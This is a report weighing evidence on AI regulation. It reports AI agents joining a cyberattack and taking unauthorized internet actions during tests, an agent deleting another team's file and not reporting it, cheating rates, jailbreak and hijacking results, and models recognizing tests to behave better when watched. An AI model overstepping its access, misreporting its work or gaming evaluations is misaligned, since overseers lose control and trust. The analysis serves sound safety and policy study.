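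Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype that led the attack, and Anthropic ran its tests as part of its checks before release. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks from developing them as well as from selling them, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not just a prototype. OpenAI seems to have thought that the Act might apply, since Euractiv links to its earlier story about the company notifying the EU of the hack under the Act.

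Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest measures would address the problem only indirectly. Taking GPT-5.6 Sol off the European market would not make a test in California safer, but the threat of removal would give a developer that wants to keep its European revenue a reason to answer questions and fix its laboratory. Three advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to go through every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

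### How long each response took

The table shows the number of days from each break-in. Anthropic has said only that the earliest of its first three cases dates from April, so its figures are ranges.

| Step | OpenAI, from July 11 | Anthropic, from April |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds a problem and starts stopping tests | 8 | 84–113 |
| Developer tells the public | 10 | 91–120 |
| Someone tells an authority | 5 or fewer (Hugging Face, to law enforcement) | Not public |
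| AI Office sends its first requests to developers | 44 | 116–145 |
| California governor orders a review of the law | 69 | 141–170 |
| Press reports an EU inquiry into the incidents | 95 | 167–196 |
| Regulator orders a remedy | None announced by early December | None announced by early December |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone knew about the incidents. Anthropic told the public six days after finding the three incidents, and OpenAI did so two days after its first alert. The five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice would have saved little time. The case from January went unnoticed for at least six months, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period because it starts only when a company learns of an incident.

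Better monitoring would have helped much more. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of its test records after the fact, and the three incidents it found in July involved only six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of one run in 100 has about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and even a sample of one in ten has less than a 50% chance. A rule that developers must monitor every dangerous test while it runs would have addressed this failure, and it would be fairly easy to audit.

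The duties already in place did not prevent the break-ins. This is weak evidence against such duties in general, because the EU could not yet enforce its rules and California's were not aimed at incidents like these. It is also unknown how many other incidents the existing rules or the companies' own policies prevented.

It is also hard to credit the law with the speed of disclosure. California did not require OpenAI's announcement, and Hugging Face had already told the police and the public about the attack, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. But OpenAI made its announcement 12 days before the EU's enforcement powers began, and Anthropic made its own three days before. Companies that expect questions from a regulator have a reason to disclose first. The timing fits that explanation, but the companies could have chosen the same dates without considering the EU.

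The companies made the first changes. Both stopped the tests as soon as they saw the problem, a month or more before the first EU requests. Regulators could still affect whether the changes last. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run will eventually end, and a company under commercial pressure could quietly relax a self-imposed monitoring rule. The Commission's questions about new security practices give it a record to compare with what the companies do later.

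### Whether a license would have helped

A license to deploy would not have covered any of these break-ins, because they happened during testing, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led its attack. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a few customers at the government's request. About two weeks later, agents running the same model inside the company were taking part in an attack on another company, with fewer safeguards than any customer would have had.

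An authority could have required secure test environments as a condition of a license to train models or a license for the whole company. Inspectors would have had a fair chance of noticing that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on its riskiest tests, but probably less chance of finding the previously unknown software flaws that the agents used. A license to deploy could also help indirectly if the authority asked about past incidents before approving a new model, but the developer could report only the incidents it had noticed.

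Licensing could increase this risk. An authority that approves models needs evidence of what they can do, so developers and officials would have to run more hacking tests, often with the safeguards switched off. Government tests can fail in this way too. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

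## Tests of models made under different rules

Independent testers can give models from different countries the same tasks and compare the results. The comparison alone doesn't explain why the models differ. Many of the published comparisons come from CAISI, which has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025.

### Chinese models in government tests

In its first large comparison, in September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%, when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's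 instructions instead of the user's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer Chinese model, released with open weights in June 2026.

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Writing working exploits as an agent | 10 tasks, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
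| Sensitive biology questions | Not published | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with publicly known attacks | 31 attacks, 4 malicious tasks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | 1 malicious task, 5 runs | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less well than closed US ones |

GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models all come from China, which required approval for public chatbots throughout this period. Yet DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tests were ten months apart and not identical, but the rules can't easily explain the difference in results.

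The set-up also explains part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including any separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without such classifiers. This is a fair test of what a criminal could get, and even generous to GLM-5.2, because anyone who hosts the weights can also remove the model's refusals.

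Testing a model's downloadable weights is a poor way to measure the effect of Chinese law, because China's approval system doesn't cover them. CAISI itself warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

When CAISI tests ability, it switches off the American models' extra safeguards to measure the most they can do. In July 2026 it and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting 41 exploit-writing tasks, but it never ran its own code on the target. The leading models did so on 20 of the tasks on average.

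Deployment safety depends on both ability and safeguards. A model that never refuses but can't carry out most attacks could do less harm than a much more capable model whose refusals occasionally fail. Chinese models have been behind on ability as well, by about eight months in the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to CAISI (2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months. If the lag shrinks, the same weak safeguards will become more dangerous.

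Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed how quickly this can happen. When Z.ai announced it on August 14, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment on September 17. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

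The two-week delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and they too compared an open-weight model with a protected commercial product. But their finding agrees with CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, in which the model never refused to write an exploit.

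Chinese researchers also test for severe risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines whether frontier models can copy themselves, and whether agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. China's filing standard sets no pass mark for these risks. Good results from a Chinese model on such tests would therefore be stronger evidence about its developer than about the filing rules.

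The effects of Chinese rules are most likely to show in political content, because the filing tests cover it in detail. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI (2025) later extended the test, scoring each model by the share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. The law is only one possible cause, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese text would learn some of these views from a censored internet, whatever its developer did to pass the filing.

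### The spread among American models

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models do on its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

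The table includes figures from Gray Swan's site and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
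| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a score of about 4%, like those of the two Claude models, doesn't necessarily mean that a model cheats on one task in 25 wherever people use it. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 4%.

All eight models come from American companies, but the scores differ by more than 30 percentage points in 12 of the 28 possible pairs. These eight include the best and worst of the 20 models, so a random sample would probably vary less. Still, a tester who compared one Chinese model with one American model could easily find a gap of 30 points that had nothing to do with national law. If the Chinese model cheated in 30% of runs, American rules would look effective if the tester compared it with GPT-6.2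 Astra, but ineffective if the tester chose Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Two of Google's models differ by almost 55 points, although Google made both under the same safety framework. The difference must come from something more specific, such as how Google trained each one. None of the laws and pledges compared earlier sets a limit on this kind of cheating.

Testing more models would give a better estimate of the average American model and the average Chinese model, but it would not isolate the effect of the laws. The comparison would still cover only two countries, which also differ in their chips, customers, languages and research traditions.

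Whether a company publishes its models' weights may matter more than where it is based. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from the American company Nvidia did badly on the cheating test, as did those from Z.ai and Moonshot. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to make 24 models misbehave. The strongest and weakest models were both American. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

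Comparing only open-weight models across countries would hide part of the effect of Chinese policy if that policy is one reason Chinese companies publish weights. If the companies publish weights purely for business reasons, including closed models would make the effects of a commercial choice look like effects of the law. Test scores alone can't show whether policy is one of the reasons.

### Comparisons that could isolate a rule

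A better experiment would keep the model the same and change the rule. Testers could ask one product the same private questions before and after a duty takes effect, or from two countries when only one has the duty. Ideally, they would test in both countries before and after the duty takes effect in one of them.

Suppose testers get past a chatbot's safeguards in 12% of attempts in each of two countries. One country then introduces a duty, and the rate falls to 5% there and 9% in the other. The company was evidently improving its safeguards anyway, by 3 percentage points, so the duty would account for only 4 of the 7 points. This assumes that any other changes affected both countries equally.

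If the company applied the same fix everywhere, both rates would fall to 5% and the duty would seem to have had no effect. The method therefore works best for products that companies deliberately vary by country, which may not be the ones where regulation does the most good.

Some restrictions do create such differences. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked access there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The study measured output, not safety, but it suggests that the block was easy to evade, which would limit any gain in safety.

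Image generators offer a more direct test. In January 2026, after users of Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of real people, the social network X said it would block such requests in countries where they were illegal. Testers could send the same harmless but prohibited requests, using photographs of people who had consented, from countries with and without the block. They could also measure how often users in a restricted country evade the block by appearing to be elsewhere.

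Open-weight models allow another version of this experiment. Testers could put the same questions to Z.ai's approved service in China and to the downloaded weights of the same model. Differences between the answers would show what Z.ai adds for its public service, including anything it adds to satisfy the authorities.

Anthropic's Fable 5 allows something close to a before-and-after comparison, because the company added a classifier to the same model after the June directive. But the main published result covers only one technique, and a narrow fix can leave a model's overall safety almost unchanged.

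Such experiments also need more requests than some current tests contain. Suppose a duty cut the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10%. In a test with 30 requests, the size of CAISI's hacking set, the number of harmful answers would fall from about six to three, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000 requests, it would fall from about 200 to 100, which would be hard to explain by chance.

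### When models recognize a test

Even a well-designed comparison can rank models in the wrong order if they recognize tests, as Bengio and colleagues report they increasingly do. For example, a model that misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes eight out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, would misbehave in only 2% of tests. A second model that misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks and never recognizes a test would misbehave in 5% of tests and look worse.

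Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so developers can't train on them directly, but a model could still detect that a situation looks artificial. A law that attaches consequences to test scores could make this problem worse by giving developers a stronger incentive to train models to do well on anything that resembles a test.

The error can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that attacks a target because it correctly believes the target is fake might behave better in real use. Testers would need to know what the model believed, and Anthropic found this hard to establish after break-ins by its own models.

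Cheating is hard to count. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If two models each cheated in 20% of runs, and a monitor caught 90% of one model's cheating and 50% of the other's, the measured rates would be 18% and 10%. NIST similarly warns that its counts describe what its review tool detected, not how any particular model behaves in general.

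In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about more serious situations. The attack on Hugging Face, which began with agents looking for test answers, makes that plausible. But it doesn't follow that a model with a score of 0.8% is safe when the stakes are high.

### What a good score can prove

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can, but it could have had the same ability and failed all ten.

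If testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a million similar requests would get dangerous help about 3,000 times. This limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot verify some claims. They accept that tests of behavior can show that a model has an ability, or put limits on bias. But a model that hides a bad goal whenever anyone tests it produces the same test results as a model with no such goal, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart.

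They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't check it reproducibly, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from test results to the claim. They list 21 laws and other governance documents and examine seven closely. For the AI Act's duties on the most capable models and for South Korea's law, they think evaluators could close the gap with better access. For SB 53, they think the necessary access isn't available on any useful scale.

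This criticism of SB 53 is probably too harsh. The law doesn't ask a developer to prove that a model has no hidden goals. The paper also lists civil penalties among the parts of SB 1047 that California dropped, although SB 53 has penalties of its own. But under any of the three approaches, officials and the public could still read a published assessment as stronger evidence than it is. The risk would be greatest for a licensing authority, because it would have to use the tests to decide whether a model could go on sale.

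Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. One method uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, however, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods can't yet settle the question on their own.

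Researchers need access to a model's weights or internal activity to use probes. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with the weaker safeguards, is easier to probe than GPT-6.2 or Claude because outside researchers can get both by downloading it. For the other two, they need the developer's permission.

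## What happened where products already need approval

There is little data on the harm from general-purpose AI. In some other fields, though, officials have counted crashes, recalls or pollution for years, and governments have tried permits, duties and voluntary programs. Two of these fields, self-driving cars and medical devices, already include AI products.

### Self-driving cars in California, Arizona and Texas

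California licenses driverless cars in stages. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy commercially. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The state tightened its rules in April 2026. The revised rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, along with a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

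In 2016 Arizona's transportation department said Uber could test self-driving cars there with "no special permits or licensing required", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*. Under the current statute, Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company can run cars without drivers once it has submitted a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and will reach a safe condition if the system fails. The state doesn't ask for test results. ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025) reported that Tesla got approval in September 2025 to test with safety drivers, within days of certifying itself.

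In 2017, Texas barred its cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, according to the City of Austin, and asked companies for little more than registration, insurance, a recording device and compliance with traffic law. Since May 28, 2026, commercial operators have needed a state authorization. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes a free application in which the company acknowledges a list of statements much like Arizona's. The authorization never expires, but the state can revoke it, which makes it a license in form. A company can get one without showing any test evidence.

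### The same robotaxi under different rules

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, most of them in these three states. It publishes its crash rates by city next to an estimate of how often human drivers would crash on the same streets. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made a separate estimate for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

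| City | State's approach | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's difference from benchmark | Difference in all reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Staged permits | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | Staged permits | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Phoenix | Company's statement | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| Austin | Company's statement; authorization since May 2026 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |

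The last column for Austin is based on two crashes, which is too few to be informative. Across all four cities, Teoh and colleagues found 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The figures don't consistently show that Waymo drives more safely where it needs a permit. Waymo had about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles in its two California cities combined, compared with 0.55 in Phoenix and Austin, which are lightly regulated. But human drivers crash more often in the parts of California where Waymo operates. Compared with them, Waymo's rate was 84% lower in California and 75% lower in the other two cities, so California looks better on that measure. Waymo's own crash rate also differs more between the two California cities than between San Francisco and Phoenix, although the same state permits cover both California cities.

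The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and other insurance researchers put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes, but that would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while the researchers used a much wider urban area. Waymo's method seems better suited to judging its own service, though the company also has an interest in the result. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rates in the independent figures are 76% to 81% lower than human drivers' across San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

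This comparison could easily miss the effects of permits. Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere, so improvements made for California would reach Phoenix too. Permits are also supposed to keep careless companies off the road, and that effect wouldn't show in a careful company's record. A better test would compare all the companies operating in each state, but Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate.

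Even this limited evidence depends on a legal duty to report. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, whatever state they operate in. The crash data come from those reports, but Waymo disclosed its mileage voluntarily. The California DMV will now require companies to report mileage too.

### What California could do to Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

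Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again, and the department found out from another agency. The department got the full video on October 13. Twenty-two days after the accident, on October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits to test without drivers and to deploy commercially.

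California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the vehicles' performance and misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. Much of what the license added was the power to act on the second ground. The state didn't have to prove that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers, which nobody outside the company could have done without its mileage data. It could act because a company that needed its trust had left the most important part of an accident out of its account. Cruise then had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problems before its driverless cars could return. It could demand a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force while it waited.

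Arizona and Texas can also stop a company, but they normally give it time to fix the problem first. In Texas, a suspension takes effect only when the decision is final, and the company can ask for a review before then. Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025) shows a similar sequence of notice and correction. A government without a permit system can still stop a company quickly. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state within about a week.

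California's permits also failed to prevent the accident, which happened after the state had approved Cruise for commercial service. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) criticizes the Public Utilities Commission for letting robotaxis expand without limit after the city had asked it to set safety requirements first. InsideEVs reported that the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier collision with a fire truck. The 2026 rules give the DMV formal power to impose such limits, including on a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and on the weather its cars may drive in. The need for these intermediate powers is probably the most useful thing California learned from Cruise, because an authority that can only approve or ban a product has to choose between overreacting and doing nothing.

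### AI medical devices that passed without clinical tests

Makers of AI medical devices usually need FDA authorization before they can sell in the United States. Most of these devices help doctors read scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 devices had come through a route called 510(k). On that route, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical study.

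The review covers every AI device the FDA had listed by August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical study for 505 of them, or 56%. Only 12 of those studies were known to be randomized trials, and the public record didn't give the design for about half of the 505.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked which of the same 903 devices were later recalled.

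| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but hardware may explain much of that difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with hardware had a 3.7% chance of recall in its first year if it had a clinical study, and 4.9% if it didn't. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap between them. Their model also adjusts for problems that users reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing causes those problems, the adjustment would hide some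 of the benefit of testing.

An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger association. It matched 950 devices to FDA recall records in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The study adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for hardware, which may be why its estimate is higher. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Both studies found an association in the same direction, and it would be surprising if testing made no difference, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

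Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 42% of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for all 510(k) devices. Better testing before release could plausibly have caught some of these faults. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data, which would suit products whose problems tend to appear early.

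Recalls are an awkward measure of safety, though. A recall can be a software correction, and companies usually start one themselves, so a firm that looks hard for faults may have more recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 510(k) devices with those that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. After nine years, the chance of a recall was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for those with premarket approval. This doesn't show that strict approval makes devices less safe, because the FDA reserves it for the most dangerous products, such as many implants. If governments license only the most capable AI models, comparing licensed and unlicensed models could easily mislead in the same way.

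### Devices approved first in Europe or first in America

Europe and the United States both require approval for risky medical devices, but for many years Europe asked for less evidence. In Europe, private companies, called notified bodies, certified that a device was safe and worked as intended. The FDA generally also wanted evidence that a high-risk device helped patients.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) used this difference to compare the two systems in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They took heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010 and followed them until January 2016, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Regulatory Approvals of Medical Devices in the EU vs the US*. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved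 first in the US. After adjustment, the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the risk of an alert or recall at any given time (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

The EU-first group included 103 devices that did not get American approval during the study. Some of their makers may have stayed out of the American market because they expected the FDA to refuse approval, and in those cases the stricter system protected Americans as intended. Others may have had purely commercial reasons. Companies may also take their most novel products to Europe first, and novel products would probably cause more problems under any rules. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Europe has since tightened its device rules, so the result describes its old system.

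Secrecy made European medical devices hard to study. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review from 2012, describes researchers who asked the makers of 192 recalled or withdrawn devices in Britain for details such as the clinical evidence, but only four answered. The review found only one direct comparison of recalls in Europe and the US, by a consulting firm that the device industry had paid. A more recent review, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, quotes a notified body that refused to share clinical data because its client considered them commercially sensitive.

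American patients waited longer for new devices because the FDA required more evidence. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined ten kinds of heart treatment and found that US authorization came three to seven years after European approval. Only 7 of the 27 European devices in their study also had American approval. Such a delay can cause or prevent deaths, depending on whether the device works. A researcher quoted in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* thought European doctors were holding back until American trial results arrived, so the gap in actual use may have been smaller than the gap in approval dates. If so, Europe was relying partly on tests that the FDA had required.

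### A voluntary program in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary safety program is Responsible Care. The American chemical industry adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to accept its codes on pollution, accidents and other subjects. For more than a decade, the program did not require independent checks that members followed the codes.

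*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the federal register of toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than nonmembers.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted statistically for companies choosing whether to join. Membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across the whole sample, so members were mostly getting cleaner too, but more slowly. These methods depend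 on assumptions about why companies join, but two studies with different designs found that members did worse.

In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible explanation for why the program did so well on accidents but so badly on pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbors breathe most of the pollution. A voluntary code may help companies do things that are already in their interest, for instance by spreading good engineering practice, but do little when the harm falls on other people.

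For AI, this suggests that companies will keep promises to protect model weights from theft more reliably than promises to prevent misuse by strangers. This is only an analogy, and publicity could change the incentives, because journalists follow a few AI companies far more closely than anyone followed thousands of chemical plants.

### Inspections chosen at random

Binding duties have better evidence behind them, because California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

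Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close. Because inspections were assigned at random, careful companies couldn't choose to be inspected, as they can choose to join a voluntary program.

Later studies suggest that workplace inspections modestly reduce injuries, but they disagree about how long the effect lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) studied a federal program that targeted workplaces above a certain injury rate. It found a decline only in injuries serious enough to affect a person's work, and only in the following year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used random selection within a federal program and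 found 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. It calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

The employers in all these studies had the same legal duties whether or not an inspector came. The experiments therefore measure what enforcement adds to a law, not what the law achieved by itself. This fits the record under the EU's AI Act, where large developers mostly published training summaries only as enforcement approached.

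### What slower drug approval costs

Requiring a license can also do harm by keeping a good product from people who need it. These victims are harder to identify than those of a bad product, because nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet deadlines for its decisions. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were reviewed under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their extreme upper limit was 56,000 years of life lost, or 40% of their lowest estimate of the benefit.

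The researchers estimated the economic value of getting drugs sooner and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The result therefore depends heavily on their assumptions about prices and demand. They counted harm only from drugs that left the market, although drugs that stay on sale can also hurt people.

The deadlines may also have made approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the paper on an FDA for AI, studied this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later, which suggests that hurried reviewers missed things. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

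Both studies compare a faster licensing authority with a slower one, so neither shows whether drugs should need approval at all. Together they suggest that hiring more reviewers is safer than telling the same number to work faster. They also leave out most of the delay. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments a company must run beforehand, not from the agency's decision. The length of the required tests would matter even more for an AI model that might be obsolete in a year.

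### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A robotaxi does one job on roads that regulators can list, and a device that looks for strokes in brain scans is similarly narrow. If California regulators are worried about robotaxis in fog, they can ban them from driving in it. Officials can't restrict a general-purpose model as easily, because the same ability is useful to both a security engineer and a thief. They can still borrow the idea of stages. A developer could release a model first to a few supervised users, then to a larger group, and to everyone only after a certain amount of use without serious trouble. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos worked a little like this, though no rule set the conditions for moving to the next stage.

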